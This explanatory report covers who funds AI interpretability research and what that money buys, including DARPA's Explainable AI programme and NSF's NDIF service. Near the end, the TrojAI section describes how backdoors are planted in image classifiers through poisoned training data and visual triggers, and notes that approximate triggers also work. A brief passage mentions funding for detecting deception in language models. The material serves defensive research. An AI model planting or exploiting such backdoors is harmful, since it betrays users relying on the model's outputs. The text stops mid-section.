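# Government funding for AI interpretability research, alongside philanthropy and industry

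## What is interpretability research, and who pays for it?

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of trained AI models, especially by examining their internal computations. Training a language model on text adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that no programmer sets by hand. Developers can therefore test what the model does without knowing how it does it. Companies, philanthropic foundations and governments all fund interpretability research, but the work they fund under that name varies considerably.

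A small experiment shows what interpretability research can involve. A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher first runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and records the activations. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with the one recorded at the same layer and position in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation held enough information about the landmark to change the answer.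 If the model still answers "Rome", the information was somewhere else. In one demonstration, copying a single activation from the word "Tower" at layer 20 changed the answer to "Paris".

Researchers call this activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for the parts of a network that cause a given behaviour. A single patch is weak evidence, so a proper study repeats the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

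The same logic can reveal a step in the model's working that never appears in its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The team found patterns of internal activity, which they call features, that corresponded to Texas. When they suppressed these and switched on the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That is good evidence for a Texas step, although the team also found a shortcut operating alongside it. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples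 were the successes. They also traced the steps through a simplified replacement model that copies the original imperfectly. On those figures, funders of this work are paying for basic science done with tools that fail more often than they succeed.

Both experiments require access to the model's internals, meaning its weights and activations. Anthropic's staff have that access for Claude. Outsiders mostly have to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the larger ones need more hardware than most university groups own. Lincroft's team, at Northeastern University, ran its experiment through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds.

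### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on giving a system's users understandable reasons for its outputs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds time-limited research for the military, ran a programme of the same name from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), targeted "an end user who depends on decisions, recommendations, or actions" of an AI system. Its example was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has flagged some activity for investigation.

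DARPA split that task into building more explainable models, designing the interface that presents the explanation, and working out the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. Work on the interface and the psychology doesn't require examining a network's internals. Nor does one of the strategies DARPA suggested for the models, which was to treat the system as a black box by varying its inputs, observing its outputs and fitting a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. Another strategy built on methods for visualising the layers of image-recognition networks, which most researchers today would call interpretability. The two fields therefore overlap, and only part of the DARPA programme counts as interpretability.

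XAI teams and mechanistic researchers differ most in how they check their work. XAI teams test whether an explanation helps users understand the system and trust it when they should. Mechanistic researchers change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as predicted. An explanation can do well in user tests and still misdescribe the model. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which people assumed that the highlighted parts of an input had caused the model's decision, when the model did not rely on them.

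The distinction between interpretability and explainability makes public funding harder to add up, because governments use the words differently from researchers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has argued for separating the two terms, but mechanistic researchers would define them nearly the other way round. NIST (2021) tied interpretation to the "goals, values, and preferences of end users". Its later AI Risk Management Framework uses explainability for "how" a system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did and what the decision means to the user.

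A search of government awards for the word "interpretability" could therefore turn up studies of user interfaces and miss a project on causal tracing. Counting every project with an XAI label would inflate the total, but excluding them all would omit some research on the internals of networks. It is safer to classify projects by what their researchers examine, and to treat any total built from titles and keywords as rough.

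### Philanthropy and industry

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and at the same time turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. Tuna and Moskovitz have supplied most of its money so far.

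Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field), and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The organisation approved one recent $10 million grant just 12 days after the first conversation.

None of those totals isolates interpretability, and the figures vary widely by category. For 2024, Coefficient Giving reports $168 million across the same broad portfolio. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, from a publication that Open Philanthropy mainly funds, put the funder's spending that year on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. (Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) Any comparison of a government's interpretability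 budget with philanthropic spending has to specify which of these figures it uses.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has a programme dedicated to interpretability. According to the foundation's *AI Interpretability*, the programme supports academics and nonprofits and concentrates on deceptive behaviour by models. Its 2026 call offered $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years. Applicants had to work on detecting deception or steering models away from it, and the foundation wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights. It excluded interpretability work with no clear application to deception.

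In industry, much of the work happens inside the companies that build the models. For example, the paper on the Dallas experiment has 27 authors, all of whom did the work at Anthropic. A company team can look inside models that outsiders cannot, and its employer decides what to study and how much to publish.

Venture capital now funds interpretability too. The startup Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The investors included Eric Schmidt, whose money also reaches the field through grants. Anthropic invested in an earlier round, described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. These investors expect a business, and the earlier round was meant to fund a commercial platform as well as research, so not all of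 this money should be counted as research spending.

### The forms that public money takes

Government is the third source, and it funds research in several ways. The type of funding largely determines who chooses the research question and who owns the results.

The most familiar form of government funding is the investigator grant, which the NSF usually uses. A university scientist proposes a project, other scientists review it, and the agency decides whether to fund it. The agency may set a theme, but the investigator chooses the question. Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, American universities can keep the inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a free licence to use them. Patent rights probably matter less for interpretability research than the freedom to publish, since most of the output is papers and code.

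A defence contract gives the government far more say over the research. DARPA excluded grants from its XAI call and offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement. The agency defined the problem and chose two test areas, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, based on Defense Department needs. Research teams could use their own test problems for the first 18 months, but for the next 30 months they had to work on common problems set by a government evaluator. Contractors usually own what they invent and the government again gets a licence, but the two sides can negotiate different terms under an "other transaction".

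With an infrastructure award, the government buys equipment or a service for many researchers to share. NSF support for NDIF is the main example in this field. The agency and the builders decide what the service can do, and users choose their own research questions. Lincroft's team held a workshop at which thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research, ran experiments on a Llama model through NDIF. One looked for gender stereotypes in the model's middle layers, a study an agency would be unlikely to commission. The host institution normally holds the equipment, and users keep their own findings. How much interpretability research such an award supports depends on how many people use the service, and for what.

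Governments also put money into pooled funds with other donors. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, leads one called the Alignment Project. Transformer reported that it launched with £15 million and backing from Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others. The partners set the scope, which includes interpretability, and applicants propose projects within it. The terms of each grant from a pooled fund determine who owns the results.

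Pooled funds are hard to count because contributions include computing time as well as cash, and a headline total can mix public money with private. The national shares may also go to quite different research. CIFAR (2026), which runs the Canadian institute's research programme, is giving each selected project $165,000 (presumably in Canadian dollars) for a year, plus computing. The projects draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, so it is unclear how many study a model's internals.

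Finally, a government can hire the researchers itself, as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of NIST, both do. Managers choose research questions based on what the government needs to know. The state also has the strongest claim on the output under this arrangement, since British civil servants produce Crown copyright material and American federal employees' official work carries no copyright within the United States. But the researchers can leave. Geoffrey Irving was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began in 2025. By the following year he was leading Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety.

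Other forms of support are still mainly proposals. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests prizes, tax credits, joint research agreements with companies and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing. That preference would require a way to rank AI systems by interpretability, which the memo concedes is difficult at present.

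Public money could enlarge the field, or it could mostly replace money that others would have spent. Coefficient Giving looks for causes that attract little attention from other funders, so a big government programme might lead it to spend elsewhere (crowding out). A public computing service might instead make private grants more productive and attract more of them. Evidence is needed on whether public money adds to philanthropic money, and on whether it buys different research. DARPA's spending on explanations for intelligence analysts may have paid for work that no foundation wanted, whereas a government grant for detecting deception in language models might go to the same laboratories that Schmidt Sciences already supports.

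## What did DARPA's Explainable AI programme buy, and what came of it?

DARPA's Explainable AI programme mainly paid for new ways of explaining AI decisions to people, and for experiments on whether the explanations helped. A smaller part of the work examined the insides of neural networks, and current interpretability research builds directly on some of it.

DARPA planned the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. The agency published its call for proposals on 10 August 2016, with proposals due by 1 November. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. The teams worked on kinds of AI that were prominent at the time, such as programs that answered questions about pictures, played StarCraft II or flew simulated drones. ChatGPT was not released until late 2022, so the programme's findings about users don't come from people working with modern chatbots.

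*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the fullest account of the programme's design. David Gunning managed the programme and David Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated it, so they were describing their own work. They explain that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explaining.

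DARPA also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, seemed the hardest to explain, while simple ones such as decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call "notional", meaning that it does not plot measurements. DARPA therefore funded many techniques at once, so that later developers could choose how much accuracy to give up.

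### Eleven development teams

DARPA selected eleven teams to build explainable systems, and each had to produce a model and an interface to explain it. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. The table lists the eleven development teams, as Gunning and Aha described them partway through the programme.

| Lead organisation | Main approach | Problem area |
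|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Extra networks that generate explanations, and networks with an explicit structure | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | A causal model built by experimenting on a trained network | Both |
| UCLA | Structured graphs of a scene, its events and their causes | Both |
| Oregon State | A small set of features that summarises a network's decisions | Autonomy |
| PARC | Explanations of what a simulated drone has learned | Autonomy |
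| Carnegie Mellon | Explanations for systems that learn by trial and error | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Visual evidence for answers about images and video | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Neurons matched to concepts, plus heatmaps | Data analytics |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models for recognising activities | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Data analytics |
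| Rutgers | Training examples that best explain a decision | Data analytics |

At least three of these teams did work that most researchers would now call interpretability. Charles River Analytics searched a trained network for its representations of concepts that a user would recognise. The team then removed or restored those concepts, recorded how the output changed, and built a causal model from the results. It tried this on a pedestrian detector and on a network that played the Atari game Amidar. This project resembles activation patching more than the others do, since the researchers learned what a concept did by changing it.

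The Oregon State team trained one network to summarise another's decisions in a few features. People couldn't interpret these features at first, so experts examined them and attached descriptions. Raytheon BBN's team, which included researchers from MIT, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then turn the neurons' activity into a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

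Three out of eleven is a minimum, because other teams, including SRI's, also visualised parts of their networks. But those three teams also had to build interfaces and test them on users, so only part of their money went on model internals. Several of the other teams avoided the internals of deep networks. UT Dallas, for example, worked with models whose structure people could read, and Rutgers explained a decision by showing the user similar cases.

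The programme's total cost is hard to establish. The clearest figure comes from one team, Charles River Analytics, which valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. The work also involved Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and Roth Cognitive Engineering. Eleven contracts of that size would come to about $88 million, but that sum is only an illustration, not a reliable figure for interpretability spending. Charles River was one of three teams that worked on both problem areas, so its contract may have been larger than most, and the sum leaves out the psychology team and the evaluator.

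DARPA required the teams to hand over their software with its source code and encouraged open-source licences, so other researchers could reuse some of the work it funded.

### Did the explanations help?

The psychology team began with a literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), which has a bibliography of about 60 pages. From this literature the team developed a simple account of how an explanation is supposed to work. A good explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning their idea of how the system behaves. A better mental model improves the user's performance on the task and helps them judge when to trust the system.

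Each step in that account can fail separately, so the evaluators measured each one. They asked users how satisfied they were, tested whether users could predict what the system would do in new situations, scored users' performance on the task, and checked whether users relied on the system when reliance was warranted. DARPA treated a user's ability to find and correct the system's errors as extra credit.

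The Naval Research Laboratory's framework for the first evaluations, in the autumn of 2018, compared four conditions:

- the explainable system with its explanations switched off
- the same system with full explanations
- the same system with some parts of the explanations removed
- a leading conventional system that could not explain itself.

The first two conditions use the same underlying system, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanation. The third helps to show which part of the explanation matters. The comparison with the conventional system can show whether a team has made its system easier to explain but so much less accurate that users would do better with the conventional one.

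By 2019, Gunning and Aha were describing later evaluations that would use problems chosen jointly by the developers and the evaluator, instead of the common problems in the original call. This probably suited such different technologies better, but it made it harder to tell which team's approach worked best.

The programme's user studies had 12,700 participants in total, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the slides for a talk that Matt Turek of DARPA gave in July 2021. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900, in person or by video call.

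Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that didn't, but improving users' performance was harder. Explanations helped only when the task was difficult enough for the user to need help, and they helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. They could also make performance worse, because reading and interpreting them takes mental effort. Turek added that the measurements could change over time, which is a reason for caution about single-session experiments.

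These findings fit together because an explanation is most valuable when it exposes a mistake the user would otherwise have accepted. On an easy task, the user already knows the answer, so an explanation is just more to read. If the AI is usually right, a user who accepts its answers will do well. An intelligence analyst sorting through false alarms often risks accepting a mistake.

The evidence for these findings is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Around 85% took part unsupervised, and online workers are a poor substitute for military analysts. Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how much explanations improved performance. It also combines studies of very different systems and comes from the agency that paid for them.

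One study did use the right kind of expert. Rutgers and GE Healthcare built a tool to explain an algorithm that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. The tool showed radiologists examples from the algorithm's training data. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's output better than they could identify the condition. This suggests they understood the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they became better at diagnosis, which is what a patient would care about.

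Oregon State's results suggest that how people use an explanation can matter as much as its content. The team adapted the military's after-action review, a routine for working out what happened on a mission and why, for people assessing an AI system. Participants who followed the routine found far more bugs, and did so more consistently. Alan Fern, a member of the team, told AIhub that the results led DARPA to extend the project's funding by a year (*Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, 2022).

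Some of the programme's gains did not depend on a user. UC Berkeley's "guided zoom" technique uses explanation algorithms to check an image classifier's first prediction. It compares the evidence behind that prediction with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and corrects the prediction if the two don't match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These improvements are small, but they run counter to the assumed trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

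Testing explanations on people at this scale was rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched a decade of the XAI literature and found only 128 papers with human evaluations, about 0.7% of the total. Many of these evaluations recruited college students, and some just asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of 312 papers. The figures probably differ because the surveys selected papers differently, but in both, most researchers proposed explanations without testing them on anyone.

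Other user studies broadly support DARPA's mixed findings. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes a review by Rong and colleagues of 97 studies published from 2018 to 2022. Explanations made people feel that they understood a system but did not persuade them that it was fair, and it was unclear whether explanations increased trust or satisfaction. People can feel that they understand a system without understanding it, so DARPA's prediction tests were a better measure of understanding than its satisfaction ratings.

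The strongest argument for spending public money on the programme is that it funded experiments on thousands of people. These are expensive and produce few exciting papers, so academic researchers rarely ran them unless a sponsor insisted.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

An explanation can do well with users but misdescribe the model, and DARPA's framework addressed this risk only indirectly. Users rated how accurate an explanation seemed but could not check whether it was. The prediction tests were more useful, since a user who believes a false explanation should predict the system's behaviour badly. But a user might predict well just by noticing patterns in the system's answers.

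The problem is clearest with saliency maps, heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the classifier's score for a label such as "dog" would change if that pixel changed slightly (the gradient of the score). It then colours the pixels with the largest effects. If the dog's face is highlighted, a user will naturally conclude that the model used the face to decide.

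Grad-CAM, the version that Raytheon BBN used, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Each of the layer's many channels produces a coarse map of where in the image it responds. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by how strongly the score depends on that channel, then adds the maps together. It keeps only the positive values, which mark the regions that raised the score.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested several of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Their first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should change a great deal. Their second test compared heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels with those from a network trained on shuffled labels,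 which it could only memorise.

Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed because their heatmaps hardly changed when the team randomised the later layers. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. They had seemed convincing because a person would expect the model to look at the outline of a dog.

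Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed, so the result does not discredit Raytheon BBN's choice of method. But passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the trained weights, not that it identifies the true reason for a decision.

Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the failures came from the images and tasks used in the tests, and might not reflect flaws in the methods. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that for moderately complex models, some widely used methods of scoring the importance of inputs can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about how the model behaves. These methods include integrated gradients, a relative of the simple heatmap described above.

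Research on users has also continued. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) collected 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications, most of them published after 2020. About half of the publications introduced a new technique and added a user study, so researchers were often testing their own inventions.

### Looking for concepts inside a network

David Bau and colleagues at MIT took a different approach, which was to ask what the individual parts of a network respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues set out the method in *Network Dissection* (2017). They started with more than 60,000 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to over a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. The method then has four steps:

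1. Run every image through a trained network and record where each unit (roughly, each artificial neuron) responds, and how strongly.
2. Set a threshold for each unit so that only its strongest 0.5% of responses count.
3. Mark the regions of each image where the unit exceeds that threshold.
4. Compare those regions with the pixels that people marked for each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. Suppose a unit's strongest responses cover 100 pixels, the lamps in the images also cover 100 pixels, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together the regions cover 150 pixels, so the score is 50 divided by 150, or about 0.33. The researchers called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. That threshold is lenient, so a unit that passes it may also respond to many other things.

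The team also checked whether the detectors were an accident of measurement by rotating the network's internal representation. This mixed the units together but kept all the information and left the network equally able to classify images. The number of distinct concept detectors fell sharply, which showed that the individual units had a connection to human concepts that an arbitrary mixture of them did not share.

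Network Dissection measures correlation, so it can't show whether the network uses a unit to recognise an object. A unit may activate whenever there is a lamp in the picture, even if the network never uses that unit to recognise lamps.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues dealt with this in *GAN Dissection* (2018). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two networks trained against each other, one to generate images and the other to tell them from real photographs. The researchers first looked for units in the generator whose activity matched the position of objects, such as trees, in the generated picture. Nobody had labelled these pictures, so a separate program identified the objects in them.

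The team then switched a group of units off and generated the picture again, or forced the units on at a chosen spot. They measured the units' causal effect by comparing how much of an object, such as a tree, appeared with the units on and with them off. Switching off the tree units removed trees from pictures of churches, and the generator filled the gaps with plausible parts of the building. Forcing the door units on could add a door to a wall but generally not to the sky, so the rest of the network evidently also affected where doors could go. The team also found units that produced visual flaws, and got more realistic pictures by switching them off.

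The Eiffel Tower experiment used the same kind of intervention. A heatmap doesn't provide that check, because making one doesn't change the model.

### Did the programme lead to today's interpretability research?

DARPA's programme can't have started this line of work, because *Network Dissection* appeared in April 2017, a month before the XAI teams began. Its public funding came from the NSF and a Defense Department fellowship, among other sources. The basic idea was older still. Raytheon BBN's neuron labelling drew on a 2015 paper by Bolei Zhou, who later worked on both dissection papers, and DARPA's call cited earlier methods for visualising layers and attaching concepts to parts of a network.

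The programme did help pay for the next step. *GAN Dissection* acknowledges DARPA's XAI programme, along with the NSF and a research laboratory run jointly by MIT and IBM. The programme's managers also seem to have valued the work, since a 2019 keynote about the programme, which ACM lists as *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had a part on Network Dissection.

Bau then applied the approach to language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model stores facts. Bau now leads NDIF, the shared service that Lincroft's team used. DARPA's programme is therefore connected to current work on model internals through one research group, whose later funders were mostly different.

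Researchers at companies developed the other main line of work. Chris Olah and colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI, devised ways to visualise what neurons respond to and to trace how they combine into circuits. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, where the team behind the Dallas experiment continued this line of research. DARPA's programme is not an obvious part of that history.

DARPA added support for an important line of research that others had begun and other funders also backed, so the claim that XAI led to today's interpretability is too strong. Bau's group might have produced GAN Dissection without DARPA's money, perhaps more slowly, but funding records can't show whether it would have.

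### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

The intelligence agencies funded a more direct examination of networks through TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), their counterpart to DARPA. It looked for backdoors, which an attacker can plant by tampering with a model's training data. A poisoned image classifier works normally until a particular trigger appears in an image, such as a coloured sticker on a road sign, and then gives the wrong answer. NIST ran tests in which research teams tried to tell poisoned networks from clean ones. TrojAI also worked with DARPA's programme on a Carnegie Mellon tool that helps a person search for triggers. The tool alters images until the classifier makes mistakes. The user looks for a recurring patch of colour or shape that might be the trigger, then adds it to other images to see whether it causes the same mistake. Turek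 reported that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated systems working alone. The team also found that an approximate copy of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it. Turek favoured using automated systems to pick out suspicious models and people to make the final decision. That may be practical for a small number of image classifiers, but it would be much harder with a language model, where a trigger could be almost any phrase.

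## How does the NSF's shared service for studying large models work?

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open-weight models on shared computers, and its software lets researchers examine and change those models' internals from a laptop. In 2024 the NSF announced $9 million for the project, which Bau's team runs at Northeastern University in Boston.

### Why researchers need shared hardware

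A commercial chatbot service returns text to its customers, but not the huge number of activations the model computes to produce each word. In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*, Bau explained that companies hide these calculations for efficiency. Most customers don't need them, but a researcher can't do activation patching without them.

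Open-weight models solve the access problem but not the hardware problem. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion weights. In the usual 16-bit format each weight takes up 2 bytes, so the memory needed is:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 GB

When NDIF began, well-equipped laboratories were using high-end graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each. The model's weights alone take up more than the 800 GB that ten of these GPUs hold, so at least eleven are needed, and the activations need more memory. A typical server holds eight GPUs, so a research group would need at least two servers and would have to split the model between them.

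The split adds work as well as cost, because researchers have to fit their experimental code around the way the model is divided, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the system. The paper suggests that a laboratory with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion weights, but that larger ones are much harder to study. Renting an ordinary AI service doesn't help, because companies design these services to answer quickly, not to let customers stop the model halfway through and change something.

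### What the $9 million pays for

HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists NSF award 2408455 as a cooperative agreement, in which the agency stays more involved than it would with an ordinary grant. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. The NSF had committed $6,191,643 by August 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start. The remaining $2.8 million or so of the announced total presumably depends on later instalments.

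The award has three planned components:

- a computing service that hosts the largest open models
- an open-source software library for writing experiments, now called NNsight
- a national training programme, with online courses and workshops.

Northeastern writes the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the computers. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges, is the partner for training. NDIF lists five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. The engineers matter because a service that outside researchers depend on needs constant maintenance, which a student finishing a thesis has little reason to provide.

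NSF announced that NDIF would use DeltaAI, a computing cluster at NCSA designed for AI. NDIF now says it runs on Delta, another NSF-supported system at the same centre. According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, an undated copy of its home page, it uses one Delta machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists eight of the H200 machines and 100 of the A40 machines, so NDIF uses an eighth of Delta's H200 machines and 6% of its A40 machines.

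Nearly all of the $9 million can reasonably count as public spending on interpretability, because the service exists for experiments on model internals. The figure probably understates what the public pays. The Delta hardware seems to be paid for from a different budget, since Delta belongs to the NSF's wider computing portfolio and the award record shows no plans to pass money to other institutions. NDIF also lists the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme for sharing computing with researchers, among its supporters.

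Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the NSF for supporting NDIF and NNsight, and Open Philanthropy for supporting six of the paper's authors, including Bau. The two funders were therefore paying some of the same people at around the same time.

### One experiment from start to finish

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the system with a short experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons about halfway through the model to a high value at the prompt's last word. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, so it might produce "lie" instead of "truth".

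The experiment goes through six steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python on their own computer. NNsight loads an outline of the model, with the size and position of every part but none of the weights, so a laptop can hold it.
2. One line of the code sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10, and another marks the model's output for saving. NNsight doesn't run these lines yet. It records them as a computation graph, a map of which operations to perform and which values each one needs.
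3. The researcher adds the instruction "remote=True", and NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file.
4. NDIF puts the request in a queue and then passes it to the GPUs that hold the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph.
5. The model processes the prompt normally until it reaches the chosen layer. The server then overwrites the three values, and the model continues from the altered state.
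6. The server collects whatever the researcher marked for saving and notifies the laptop, which downloads it.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define two kinds of connection between the researcher's graph and the model's. Suppose the model's graph has values V and operations A, and the researcher's has values V′ and operations A′. A "getter" feeds one of the model's values into one of the researcher's operations, so the getters are a subset of V × A′. A "setter" feeds one of the researcher's values into one of the model's operations, so the setters are a subset of V′ × A. The experiment above uses a setter to put the number 10 into the model. The Eiffel Tower experiment needs a getter to read an activation from one prompt and a setter to write it into another.

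The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can use an activation from layer 5 to change layer 20, but can't use layer 20 to change layer 5 on the same pass through the model, because layer 20 depends on layer 5's output.

The same method lets users collect gradients as well as activations, and train small additions to a model on the server. The paper includes code for training such additions to a 70-billion-weight Llama. A researcher can develop an experiment with a small model on their own computer, then run nearly the same code on a large one through NDIF. NNsight can also catch some mistakes before sending a request by checking whether the data have compatible shapes.

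### How researchers share one model

On an ordinary university supercomputer, a researcher reserves a machine, loads a model and has sole use of the machine until the reservation ends. The GPUs sit idle while the researcher looks at the results or fixes a bug. NDIF instead loads the model once and keeps it running for everyone. A request may take only a fraction of a second, and the next user's request can then run on the same copy.

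In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, users take turns. The team planned to combine several users' prompts into one batch, so that a single pass through the model would serve all of them. NDIF's *The Fabric* now describes users as sharing models "simultaneously", so the team may have added batching since.

Researchers can share a model only if one user's experiment can't spoil another's. NDIF applies each change to a single request and leaves the underlying model as it was. Users who want to alter the weights work on a copy of them. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code they like inside a model. That is more flexible but makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model, which a large AI company can afford more easily than a university can.

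Companies sometimes require people to accept a licence before they can access an open-weight model. These restrictions also apply on NDIF, because NNsight has to fetch the model's outline from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their models, and the developer controls access there.

### How fast is it?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the system's speed in three ways, each time measuring how long activation patching took on 32 examples from a standard set of sentences.

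The researchers first ran NNsight on their own hardware, without NDIF, and compared it with three other software libraries. On Llama 3.1 8B, a round of patching took 0.335 seconds with NNsight and between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds with the others. Loading the model took about 6 seconds with NNsight and 4.5, 5.7 and 20.6 seconds with the others. A researcher who already has enough GPUs therefore has little reason to choose NNsight for its speed.

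The team then compared NDIF with a reserved machine, using models with between 125 million and 66 billion weights. On the reserved machine, loading time rose almost in proportion to model size. With NDIF it was negligible, because the model was already loaded. Sending the request over the network added a roughly constant delay, which outweighed the loading time saved for the smallest models. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

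The third comparison was with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host part of a large model. The two performed about equally at simply running the model. NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send activations to the user's computer, where the user's code changes them and sends them back. NDIF makes the change on the server and can return just the final measurement.

The developers ran these tests on their own system. The largest model they tested had 66 billion weights, less than a sixth the size of the Llama model that is the best argument for NDIF. The advantage should grow with size, since bigger models take longer to load. But users of a free public service also have to wait for each other, and a long queue could easily cancel out a few seconds' saving. More importantly, NDIF lets people run experiments that they couldn't run at all on their own hardware.

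### Do researchers study models that are too small?

The case for NDIF assumes that researchers would study larger models if they could. To see which models researchers were using, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research and kept the 184 papers with experiments on the internals of open-weight language models. They recorded the largest model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

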